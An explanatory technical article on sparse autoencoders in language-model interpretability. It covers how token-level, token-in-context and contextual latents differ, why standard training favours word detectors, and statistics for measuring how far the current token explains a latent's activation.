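# Token-level and contextual features in sparse autoencoders: how to tell them apart and why it matters

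## What a sparse autoencoder latent is and what it can respond to

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can name. These parts are the autoencoder's units, called latents. On any piece of text, nearly all latents are zero and a few are positive. Researchers label a latent by reading the passages where its value is highest, so a latent that peaks on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge gets the label "Golden Gate Bridge".

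Single neurons in language models are hard to interpret because they tend to react to several unrelated things at once. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that reacts to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. An SAE is an attempt to recover those combinations. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, worked on a one-layer toy model, but open collections of ready-made SAEs now cover whole families of full-sized models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) does the same for seven models in Alibaba's Qwen series.

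People use labelled latents to steer a model's output or to monitor a model for signs of some behaviour. A wrong label makes both uses unreliable, and it is very easy to label a latent as a broad concept when it responds only to a particular word. For example, a latent labelled "backtracking in reasoning" may respond only to the word "wait".

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Text can be split in odd places. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the word "Pattern" can be split into " P" and "attern", and a single Arabic letter can take up two tokens.

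The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers known as its embedding, and sends that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to what is already there. The running total at a given position is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define as the sum of the original embedding and the output of all previous layers. For position $t$, holding token $w_t$:

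$$x_t = e(w_t) + \sum_{\ell}\left(a_t^{\ell} + m_t^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $e(w_t)$ is the embedding (in some models it includes a vector for the position), and $a_t^{\ell}$ and $m_t^{\ell}$ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $\ell$ add. Attention heads copy information from the residual stream of one token into that of another, while the MLP is a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) states that a head at position $i$ reads from every position $j \le i$ and from no later ones.

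So information about other tokens can enter $x_t$ only through attention. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. With attention layers, the vector at a position can contain information about the current token and every token before it.

The activation at a token doesn't depend on later tokens. In the phrase "The space between his teeth", the words that show which kind of space is meant all come after "space". The activation at "space", and any latent computed from it, can therefore encode at most a prediction of the word's sense.

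### Encoder, decoder and loss

To train an SAE, researchers choose a place in the model, run a large body of text through it and collect the activation vector at every token position. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion such vectors, from inside the MLP; most later work uses the residual stream. The autoencoder then learns to compress each vector into a few active units and rebuild it from them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version like this:

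$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It takes a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and returns a vector $z$ of $n$ numbers, with $n$ usually many times larger than $d$. The function ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line, the decoder, turns $z$ back into $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make this loss small:

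$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the values in $z$, which are never negative. This penalty encourages the autoencoder to use few active units. But the autoencoder could also lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and enlarging the decoder weights to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) prevents this by multiplying each value in the penalty by the length of the matching decoder column.

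Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty altogether. Their TopK rule keeps the $k$ largest values at each position and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

Several variants are in use. BatchTopK applies the quota of active latents across a whole batch of tokens, so some positions get more than others. JumpReLU, which *Gemma Scope 2* uses, zeroes any value below a threshold learned in training. One of the *Qwen-Scope* autoencoders takes residual-stream vectors of 4,096 numbers and has about 65,000 latents, of which 50, or roughly one in 1,300, are active on each token.

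A latent is one coordinate of $z$. Many papers call it a "feature", a word also used for the property the unit supposedly represents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) reserves "latent" for the unit. The distinction is worth keeping because the difficulty lies in finding out which property goes with which unit. The value $z_i$ at a position is latent $i$'s activation there. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation whenever it is active. The decoder vector is also evidence about what the latent represents.

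The top-activating examples are the snippets of text on which $z_i$ is largest. Templeton and colleagues, who trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, drew their illustrations from the top 20 inputs for each latent, with a colour behind each token to show how strongly the latent fired. The five snippets they print for the Golden Gate Bridge latent all contain the bridge's name, so a reader couldn't tell from them alone whether the latent only detects the phrase "Golden Gate". The evidence that it responds to something broader is that it also fires on pictures of the bridge, which contain no words, and more weakly on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

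### What an activation can depend on

All the SAEs described so far are per-token SAEs. They encode each position separately, from that position's vector, and have no access to the text. It would be natural to conclude that their latents can only describe single tokens. They can do more, because the model's attention layers have already mixed earlier tokens into the vector before the SAE receives it. The activation of latent $i$ at position $t$ is some function of the whole text up to that point:

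$$z_i(t) = F_i(w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_t)$$

Latents can be classified by what $F_i$ depends on. A token-level latent, or token detector, depends only on $w_t$, so it has the same value on a given token wherever that token appears. A contextual latent tracks some property of the surrounding text and fires on many different tokens while that property holds. A token-in-context latent fires only on a particular token in particular surroundings.

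The same mechanism produces all of these responses. Before the ReLU, a latent's value is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x_t$ plus an offset. Suppose that the embedding of "the" contributes 3 to the sum and other tokens contribute 0, and that the information that attention has copied in contributes 3 inside mathematical prose and 0 elsewhere. With an offset of −5, the latent needs both contributions, so its value is 1 on "the" in mathematical prose and 0 everywhere else. With an offset of −2, its value is 4 on "the" in mathematical prose, 1 on every other word of mathematical prose, and 1 on "the" elsewhere. The two latents behave very differently across a corpus, but they have the same top-activating examples, all of them "the" in mathematical prose.

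Real activations do not divide so neatly, because what the layers add at a position also depends on the token there. The TopK rule also keeps a latent's value only if it is among the $k$ largest at that position, so a latent whose weights respond purely to a word can still drop to zero where enough other latents have larger values. In practice, how far the current token determines a latent's value is therefore always a matter of degree.

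### The kinds of latent, by how much text they need

A single-token latent is a token-level latent that responds to one vocabulary item and its variants. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, list several from the small model GPT-2. One responds to "Manhattan" with or without capitals, and another responds to "follow", "follows", "followed" and "following".

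A token-level latent can also cover a set of related tokens. Bricken and colleagues found one for text in capital letters, a property generally visible in the token itself. There is no sharp line between these latents and those for a single token. For example, the latent that Cho and colleagues list for "Parks" also responds to "Park", "parking" and "Recreation". This latent is in the model's Layer 0, which according to the paper encodes token identity before attention moves information between positions. It must therefore be responding to the vector for "Recreation" itself, rather than to context from the stock phrase "Parks and Recreation".

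A short-phrase latent responds to the current token together with the word or two before it. Bricken and colleagues report one that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". That prediction makes sense only when the hyphen comes right after "COVID". Gao and colleagues mention a unit from earlier work that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" but not on "stop" in other contexts.

Token-in-context latents respond to one token in a particular type of text, rather than beside a fixed neighbour. The classic example is "the". Bricken and colleagues trained a series of SAEs of increasing size on the same one-layer model. The smallest, with 512 latents, has one that fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose. When it is active, the model raises the probability of words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In an SAE with 16,384 latents, several narrower latents replace it.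 The latent for "the" in writing about machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", the one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for gravitation and field theory promotes "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". An even larger SAE in the series has more than a hundred latents that respond mostly to "the", each in a different context.

A hundred versions of "the" are useful because the noun likely to come next differs between them, even though the article means the same in each, and the model's job is to predict the next token. This also explains why the mathematical "the" latent fires on "this" and "special" when a noun phrase follows. Judging by its effects, the latent represents an upcoming mathematical noun phrase, and "the" is the most common sign of one.

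A word-sense latent responds to a word when the surrounding text gives it a particular meaning. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) took 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half using it in the same sense and half in different senses. They placed each sentence in a fixed template with the target word, found the most active latent at that word and computed which output tokens its decoder vector promotes. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, these tokens include "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", while for the space between someone's teeth they include "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated".

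That pair is convincing, but others in the paper are less so. For "ball" in the sense of a formal dance, the top tokens are "oons", "istics" and "oon", which complete the spellings of "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon" and have nothing to do with dancing. Minegishi and colleagues concede that the most active latent may not be the one that carries the word's meaning. They also report that a word's different senses get different top latents more often from about the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers onward. This fits the idea that attention distinguishes senses gradually, although an SAE that fires at random gets the best possible score on the same measure.

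Other latents respond to the topic, format or language of a passage, and these are the contextual latents proper. Bricken and colleagues studied one for DNA sequences, the long strings of A, C, G and T that appear in biology papers. The token "CAT" can belong to such a string or to a sentence about a pet, so they scored text for DNA in groups of at least two tokens. The latent's activations agreed well with the score (a correlation of 0.8), and most of the disagreements were DNA that the score had missed. For instance, the latent fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", where the prefix is not DNA but the letters after it are. It can also stay inactive for the first few tokens of a sequence, when there is too little preceding text to identify the sequence as DNA.

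Their latent for base64, an encoding that turns computer data into strings of letters and digits, raises the same issue. The token "fr" occurs in such strings and is also an abbreviation for French, so only the surrounding text can distinguish the two uses. In larger models the topics become broader. Templeton and colleagues show a latent that is active in discussions of neuroscience books, cognitive science courses and the philosophy of mind.

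A latent for a language can be partly token-level and partly contextual. Hebrew characters are almost enough to identify the language from a single token, and a latent that responded only to them would be token-level. But the Hebrew latent that Bricken and colleagues describe also activates strongly on spaces and punctuation marks, which belong to no particular script, so those activations must depend on the surrounding text. A latent for French has to use context even on many tokens made of letters, because French shares most of its letters and many of its tokens with English.

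Some contextual latents have no stable topic, so no single label fits them. Sun and colleagues examined very high-density latents, which are active at a large share of token positions, in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Some of these, which they call context-binding latents, stay on over long chunks of text and seem to track whatever the chunk is about. A pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers steered the model's output along one of the two directions, a language model acting as judge could nearly always match the result to examples from the same article. It rated about 4% of cases unclear, compared with 71% when the examples came from other articles.

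Finally, position latents depend on where a token is in the text and hardly at all on what the words are. Sun and colleagues looked for latents whose direction in the activations correlates with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text, and found all three kinds. A latent that tracks distance from the start has, in a sense, the longest reach of any, because it depends on the number of tokens so far, but it carries the least information about the text. The latents that track paragraphs ignore line breaks that the researchers inserted for formatting, which suggests that they follow real breaks in the text and do more than count tokens since the last line break.

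### A scale, and a separate question about abstraction

Apart from the position latents, these kinds lie on a continuum, from latents that depend entirely on the current token to latents that hardly depend on it, with many in between. A latent's place on it also depends on the size of the SAE that contains it. The 512-latent SAE of Bricken and colleagues has one latent that seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. Their 4,096-latent SAE has three base64 latents. One fires more on letters, one fires more on digits, and the third, which was harder to interpret, responds to base64 strings that decode to ordinary readable text. So a purely contextual latent had split into three, two of which depend partly on the token. Bricken and colleagues also saw latents for a single token split into latents for that token in various contexts.

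This scale describes where a latent's information comes from, the current token or the text before it. It doesn't rank latents from word detectors up to deep concepts, because how abstract a property is, meaning how far it lies from spelling, format and fixed wording, is a separate question. A latent that relies only on the current token can respond to an abstract property, while one that relies on earlier text can respond to something as superficial as formatting.

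| | Shallow property | Abstract property |
|---|---|---|
| The current token settles it | The word "Manhattan", in any casing | Any of ten synonyms for "angry" |
| The surrounding text settles it | Text in French; a base64 string | A change of plan, however worded |

A latent that fires on ten synonyms groups words by meaning, which no rule about letters would reproduce. It is still a lookup table, because it fires on "furious" in a novel, a dictionary or a film title, whether or not anyone is angry. A latent for French text, in contrast, may draw on dozens of earlier tokens and fire on commas and numerals, but it indicates only which language the text is in. The latents that attract most interest combine context with abstraction. Templeton and colleagues describe some that respond both to computer code with a security hole and to general discussion of security holes.

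*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 latents from a standard BatchTopK SAE on the model Qwen3.5-9B-Base and counted how many stood for something "high-level". A latent passed if at least six of ten strongly activating passages, each from a different document, shared a stable meaning or function, and if no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them. Only 17.2% passed. This percentage measures how many latents are abstract, not how many are contextual. A latent that marks the distance from the last paragraph break depends heavily on context but should fail the test, while the ten-synonym latent might well pass, depending on whether the judge counts a list of words as a surface rule. The figure is therefore little help in estimating how many of the other 82.8% are word detectors.

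### Three readings of the same examples

Suppose that the strongest examples for some latent look like these, with the peak activation on "wait" each time:

- "so the total is 74. Wait, 12 times 7 is 84"
- "which gives x = 3. But wait, x has to be even"
- "the second train leaves first. No, wait, it leaves at noon"
- "then the proof is complete. Wait, I never used the second assumption"

A researcher would probably label the latent "backtracking" or "noticing a mistake", and the examples do fit a contextual latent of that kind whose activation happens to peak on the word that makes the change of course clear. They fit equally well with a token-in-context latent that responds to "wait" when it opens a correction, but to no other sign of one. They also fit a single-token latent for "wait" if the sampled text contains a lot of worked reasoning.

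Two sentences from Wang and colleagues would distinguish the three readings. "Please wait by the entrance" has the word but no backtracking, so only the single-token latent should fire. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" has backtracking without the word, so only the contextual latent should fire. Sentences like these are scarce among top-activating examples because, as the arithmetic about "the" showed, sorting by strength favours passages where the word and the situation occur together. All three kinds of latent would fire on those passages. Wang and colleagues show a latent from a standard SAE that fires on "wait" whether or not the passage involves backtracking. This is unlikely to be a rare accident, since *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked candidates for "reasoning" latents,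 depending on the model, layer and dataset, had their activation concentrated on a small set of tokens.

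## Why sparse autoencoders learn so many token detectors

An SAE's training loss sums squared error over token positions and limits how many latents can be active. Training therefore favours latents that cut the error at many positions, by a large amount, or both, whether or not they correspond to concepts. Detectors for words and short phrases do this well. There are four main explanations of why, with support ranging from direct measurement to a theorem about a toy model to an argument that nobody has tested properly.

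### Short sequences repeat and long ones do not

A training text of 256 tokens yields 256 vectors, one per position, each of which depends on its own token and everything before it. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) points out that these examples are unevenly distributed. Right after the marker that opens a text, there are only as many possible activations as there are tokens in the vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2. One position later there are up to 2.5 billion, and before long almost every activation is new. Dooms and Wilhelm also counted n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens, in a large collection of web pages. The forum version of the paper reports that about 2,000 n-grams may outnumber an arbitrary one by more than a million to one. A loss that sums over positions therefore depends far more on common n-grams such as " of the" than on any particular passage about a specialized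 topic.

Dooms and Wilhelm looked for the effect in RES-JB, a public set of SAEs that Joseph Bloom trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. In layers 5, 8 and 11, the SAEs reconstruct more common tokens with less error. More common tokens also activate fewer latents. The trend in error is weaker for pairs of tokens, perhaps because common pairs consist of common tokens.

They estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly rebuild common single tokens and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs. The two groups must overlap, since they add up to more than 100%. Their counts for layer 8 help explain the first figure. In that layer, 76% of latents fire on at least one token presented alone. For 39% of these, the token that activates the latent most strongly in isolation is also the one it responds to in longer text. For 66%, at least one of the tokens that activate the latent in isolation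 matches. These shares are about 30% and 50% of all latents, on either side of the 35% to 45% estimate. They also labelled the layer's first 21 latents by hand. Nine respond to one token each, such as "Pier", "told" or "With", and three more each respond to a small set, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

These figures depend heavily on the definition of a token detector. Cho and colleagues searched the same set of SAEs and found exactly one single-token latent in layer 8. But their filter accepts only whole words, a condition that by itself cuts the count over all twelve layers from 4,227 to 364. It also requires the strongest activation among a latent's top examples to exceed the next by at least 30%. Read literally, that rule excludes a latent that fires equally hard on every "told", even though such a latent is a pure token detector. The low count is therefore not good evidence against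 the higher estimate.

Cho and colleagues also conclude that tokens of middling frequency are the most likely to get their own latent, which seems to contradict the explanation based on frequency. In GPT-2's first layer, 66.5% of their single-token latents belong to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, and only 5.7% to the top 1,000. But the middle band contains nine times as many tokens as the top one. The rates per token are close, at roughly 2.4% for the middle band and 1.9% for the top, while the rate for rarer tokens is about 0.2%. Higher frequency therefore seems to make a token much more likely to get its own latent, but only up to a point.

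Dooms and Wilhelm measured the imbalance in the text and its correlation with reconstruction error. They call it a hypothesis that this imbalance leads SAEs to learn token detectors, and they did not test it directly by training an SAE on rebalanced text. The argument also has a gap, because exact repeats of an activation vector are common only at the start of a text, and just one vector in 256 comes from a lone token after the opening marker. The word "told" at position 180 counts as a repeat only if its activation there is close to the activation for "told" by itself.

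### The last few tokens nearly fix the activation

GPT-2 small's hidden states depend surprisingly heavily on the most recent tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the model's hidden state for a whole prompt with its hidden state for only the last n tokens. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Three tokens were generally enough for an adequate approximation at every layer.

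In a second experiment, they ran about 38,000 prompts through several models and compared each prompt's final vector with the vectors the model produces for every vocabulary item on its own. As a control, they also compared it with the vector for the prompt's first token. The vector for the final token on its own was often among the closest matches. In more than 20% of prompts it was the closest, counting variants that differ only in spacing or capitals as the same token. This held in every layer and model they tested, including Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

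The forum version of *Tokenized SAEs* adds a stricter test on GPT-2. In layers 5 to 10, the nearest lone-token vector identifies the last token of a 128-token prompt 35% to 77% of the time. This rises to 88% to 98% with vectors from the per-token lookup table that the paper proposes as a remedy.

Under these conditions, a squared-error loss will favor token detectors. If the cosine between an activation and the lone-token vector is 0.9, a scaled copy of the lone-token vector accounts for 81% of the activation's squared length. An SAE can therefore reconstruct most of the activation with one latent per common token and use its remaining latents for corrections. This doesn't require the model to have learned anything deep, so token detectors should appear even in SAEs trained on networks with random weights.

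This cause has the most direct evidence of the four, but an approximation can be close to an activation in squared error without having the same effect on the model. The forum version of *Tokenized SAEs* states that an n-gram approximation does not match the full activation on the model's prediction loss. The part of the activation that the approximation misses has a small norm but matters a good deal to the output, and the standard SAE loss gives it no extra weight.

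### Paying for a passage at every token

A per-token SAE gets no credit for consistency along a text. In the training setup of Dooms and Wilhelm, activations go into a buffer of about 128,000 and come out in random batches of 4,096, so neighbouring positions rarely even appear together. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, put the point in statistical terms. Minimising the SAE loss amounts to finding the most probable latents under a prior of the form

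$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\left(-\lambda \mathcal{R}(z_t)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the sparsity penalty. (Their version has a second term for hard limits such as TopK.) Because the prior is a product over positions, it treats the latents at each position as independent of all the others. If a text is in French at token 50, a French latent is no cheaper at token 51.

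This is the starting point for a conjecture called spurious localization. Being in French is equally true of every position in a French passage, but the sparsity penalty applies again at each position where the latent is active. Suppose that the property contributes an amount $c$ along the latent's decoder vector, which has length 1. With an L1 penalty, the best activation minimises $(c - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the solution is

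$$z = \max\left(c - \lambda/2,\ 0\right)$$

If $\lambda/2$ is 1 and $c$ varies between 0.8 and 1.3 as the words change, the latent switches on and off along a passage that is entirely in French. A reader who saw that the top examples were all French would naturally label the latent "French text", but that label doesn't explain why it fires on one comma and not on the next. A TopK SAE can produce the same effect, because the latent has to be among the $k$ largest at each position separately.

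The second part of the conjecture, that SAEs prefer localised properties to begin with, seems weaker. A long-lasting property incurs the sparsity penalty at every position, but representing it also reduces the error at every position, so its length alone is no disadvantage. It loses out only if its contribution at each position is small compared with the token's. Given the cosine results, that is probably often the case, but then the makeup of the activations explains most of the preference.

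Some later measurements bear on the first part. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, asked what happens to the model's activations after a latent has fired. Let $p_j(t)$ be the projection of the activation at position $t$ onto the direction of latent $j$'s decoder vector. They define persistence after $\tau$ tokens as

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p_j(t+\tau) \mid z_j(t) > 0\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p_j(t)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[p_j(t) \mid z_j(t) > 0\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p_j(t)\right]}$$

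A value of 1 means the rise in projection when the latent fired remains in full, and 0 means the projection has returned to its average. In both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, persistence declines more slowly in natural documents than in control texts assembled from sentences of different documents, so the directions track something about the document. But the measure doesn't show whether the latent itself has stopped firing in the meantime, which is what the conjecture is about.

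In a more direct test, they took the latents' activations from a few tokens earlier, rescaled them and added their contribution to the SAE's reconstruction of the current position. This reduced the error on held-out text, but by less when the activations came from further back, and not at all when they came from shuffled documents. Standard SAEs therefore miss part of the model's activation along the directions of latents that were active a few tokens earlier. Spurious localization predicts this, but the result doesn't show how often a latent switches off while its property still holds.

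Lubana and colleagues also prove that an SAE with low error must use different sets of active latents for some pairs of nearby activations if activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active latents per position. They find that the number of dimensions grows with position in the text, so a fixed number of active latents becomes more limiting later in a passage. However, activations that are close together as vectors need not come from adjacent tokens. Spurious localization remains a conjecture, supported by some decent circumstantial evidence.

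### One stable cue against many variations

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* offers a more mathematical reason, using a deliberately simple model of a behaviour that comes with a verbal cue. Backtracking in a worked solution could be the behaviour and "wait" the cue. The activation is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, which is the same every time, and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between instances of the behaviour, such as phrasing and the division into steps, and $b$ sets its strength. The vector $g$ is random and spread evenly over the $k-1$ directions $v_2, \ldots, v_k$, with an average squared length of 1. All the directions $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ are perpendicular to each other and have length 1.

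The SAE in this model has a perfect dictionary, with one decoder vector for each true direction, and its code $z$ minimises the squared error plus $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. Because the directions are perpendicular, the problem splits into $k$ separate ones, each with the same kind of solution as in the French example. The code shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue survives as $a - \lambda/2$. The behaviour, however, consists of many coordinates with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, and as $k$ grows, fewer and fewer of them clear the threshold. The theorem puts a limit on what remains:

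$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert_2^2\right] \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For a numerical case, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, so that the cue and the behaviour are equally strong overall and the threshold is 0.25. The code keeps the cue at 0.75, or 56% of its squared length, whatever the value of $k$. The behaviour fares as follows:

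| Directions the behaviour spreads over | Typical size of each coordinate | Share of squared length kept: upper bound | Share kept: exact expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | no limit (above 100%) | 42% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 29% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.4% | 0.24% |

At 100 directions, the code retains almost none of the behaviour, even though the activation contains as much of the behaviour as of the cue.

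The effect differs from feature absorption, in which a narrow latent replaces a broader one on some inputs. For example, a latent for the word "short" can fire in place of a latent for words that start with "s". Unlike absorption, the theorem doesn't require one property to be nested inside another, only a difference in dimension.

It is a proof about an L1 penalty, and the TopK version is much weaker. There, the expected share of the behaviour that the code keeps is at most

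$$\frac{K}{k-1}\left(2\ln\left(2(k-1)\right) + 2\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of active latents. With 50 active latents and a behaviour spread over 4,000 directions, about the full width of some models' residual stream, the limit is 25%. With 100 directions it is no limit at all, and keeping the 50 largest coordinates would in fact preserve over 90% of the behaviour, provided that nothing else competed for those 50 places. In a real activation, plenty does. Neither result covers JumpReLU, the rule in the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders on which the same paper runs most of its main experiments.

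The paper presents the theory as motivation for those experiments and notes that it analyses an idealised decoding step and leaves out how an SAE learns its dictionary. The overall findings don't rule out latents that respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or information about reasoning spread over many latents.

A more basic reservation is that the theoretical model assumes the cue has a fixed direction and the behaviour has none. If a language model did have one stable direction for changing course, the theorem would apply to that direction too, and the SAE would keep it. The result therefore explains why sparse codes favour whatever is constant over whatever varies, but not why the constant part is usually a word, which is an empirical matter.

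### What a wider dictionary adds

Dooms and Wilhelm compared SAEs of different sizes for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They presented every vocabulary item on its own and counted how many tokens strongly activate each latent. The small SAEs have too few latents to devote any to individual tokens or small groups of tokens. Medium-sized SAEs have latents that respond to several tokens. In the largest SAEs, the latents respond to specific tokens, although a larger SAE could in principle use its extra latents for rarer concepts.

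Training favors splitting latents by token because this makes the reconstruction more accurate without increasing the number of active latents. If three separate latents replace a single latent for "weeks", "months" and "years", only one of them is active at any position, because a position holds only one token. Cho and colleagues found that their single-token latents almost never fire together, as this explanation would suggest.

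It is less clear whether token detectors make up a larger share of a wider SAE. Cho and colleagues report that single-token latents in GPT-2 small rise from 0.8% of all latents (about 25) to 1.48% (about 364) as the SAE grows from 4 to 32 times the width of the residual stream.

To compare widths on Gemma-2-2B, they used a different method, which selects only latents whose score is above the 99th percentile for their layer. The share was 0.96% with about 16,000 latents and 1.00% with about 65,000. But this method can never select more than about 1% of latents, so the similar shares are almost no evidence about how width affects the share.

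In the discussion below the forum version of *Tokenized SAEs*, larger SAEs have a smaller share of latents that resemble the vector for some token. The share is about 25% in an SAE 64 times the width of GPT-2's residual stream, compared with up to 66% in smaller ones. These shares are hard to compare because the smaller SAEs also have fewer dead latents, which practically never fire.

The share of latents that detect single tokens would plausibly fall once a sparse autoencoder is wide enough, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can occupy only so many of them. After that, additional latents for a token have to depend on its context, as with the hundred-odd latents for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found. The problem therefore remains at greater width, because some single-token latents become token-in-context latents, which are harder to tell apart from concepts.

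### Whether the model itself is mostly local

SAEs may learn so many token detectors because of a flaw in the method. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, find this more plausible than a version of the alternative, that token information is most of what a model represents at these layers. They trained SAEs on the same models and layers as their standard baselines, with the same number of latents and the same sparsity, but added a loss term that rewards some of the latents for staying similar across adjacent tokens. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover facts about exam questions from the latents. Probes on the new latents were much better at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying the token's part of speech. Both kinds of SAE were trained on the same activations,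 so those activations contained contextual information that the standard loss had failed to bring out.

A probe can succeed on a faint signal, so this doesn't show how much of the activation is contextual. Lubana and colleagues found that up to 80% of the variance in an activation lies within the space spanned by the activations at the 500 preceding positions. This can be true even if three tokens nearly fix the vector, because the two contributions can overlap. For example, words recur within a document, and 500 vectors span a fair part of a space with a few thousand dimensions. The 80% is therefore a generous estimate of how much comes from context.

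Their stronger evidence comes from layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, where they separated the activations along a text into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part, each with half the energy. They then compared both parts with the latents of three standard SAEs, using a similarity index that runs from 0 to 1. The latents scored 0.54 against the fast part and only 0.35 to 0.37 against the slow part. If SAEs simply mirrored what the model represents, we would expect the two scores to be about equal.

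The objection is stronger in early layers. In GPT-2 small, 331 of the 364 latents that passed the strict filter of Cho and colleagues are in the first layer, where attention has had little or no chance to add context, so "token detector" is probably a fair description of how latents there activate. Dooms and Wilhelm also found that single tokens drive latents mostly in early layers, and pairs of tokens in later ones. They measured similarity only in models up to Gemma 2B, and the forum version of *Tokenized SAEs* lists as a possible weakness that the current token may account for less of the activation in larger models.

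## Measuring how far the current token explains a latent's activation

The easiest way to measure how much a latent depends on the current token is to run the SAE over a large text sample, record each activation with its token, and compute a statistic from these records. This requires no new text and no changes to the model. Researchers have proposed about half a dozen such statistics, several of them for language model neurons before SAEs became common. These also work for latents without modification, because a neuron, like a latent, has one activation per position. The statistics measure different things, and one can indicate that a latent is token-level while another indicates that the same latent is contextual.

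### Token share of variance

Let $f$ be a latent's activation at a randomly chosen position and $w$ the token there. Some of the variation in $f$ is between tokens and some is between occurrences of the same token:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid w]\right) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid w)\right]$$

The token share of variance is the first part divided by the total:

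$$S = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid w]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The token's share of the variance is the variance of the activations after replacing each one with the average for its token, divided by their original variance. The share is 1 if a given token always produces the same activation, and 0 if the average activation is the same for every token.

The measure goes back at least to Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, who studied translation systems built from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word. For the neurons that they ranked as most important in an English–Spanish system, they reported how much of the variance disappears once the current word is known, and how much disappears once the position in the sentence is known. Four of these neurons show the range:

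| Neuron | Explained by the word | Explained by the position |
|---|---|---|
| 260 | 94% | 0.71% |
| 464 | 10% | 92% |
| 124 | 48% | 77% |
| 221 | 30% | 1% |

Neuron 260 is close to a pure word detector, and neuron 464 is close to a position counter. The figures for neuron 124 add up to 125%, which is possible because words and positions are related (a full stop usually comes last). Neither figure is high for neuron 221, so it is the best candidate of the four for following context. The share explained by position is worth calculating for SAE latents too, because a latent whose activation depends only on the number of tokens since the last paragraph break would have a low token share even though it doesn't follow any topic.

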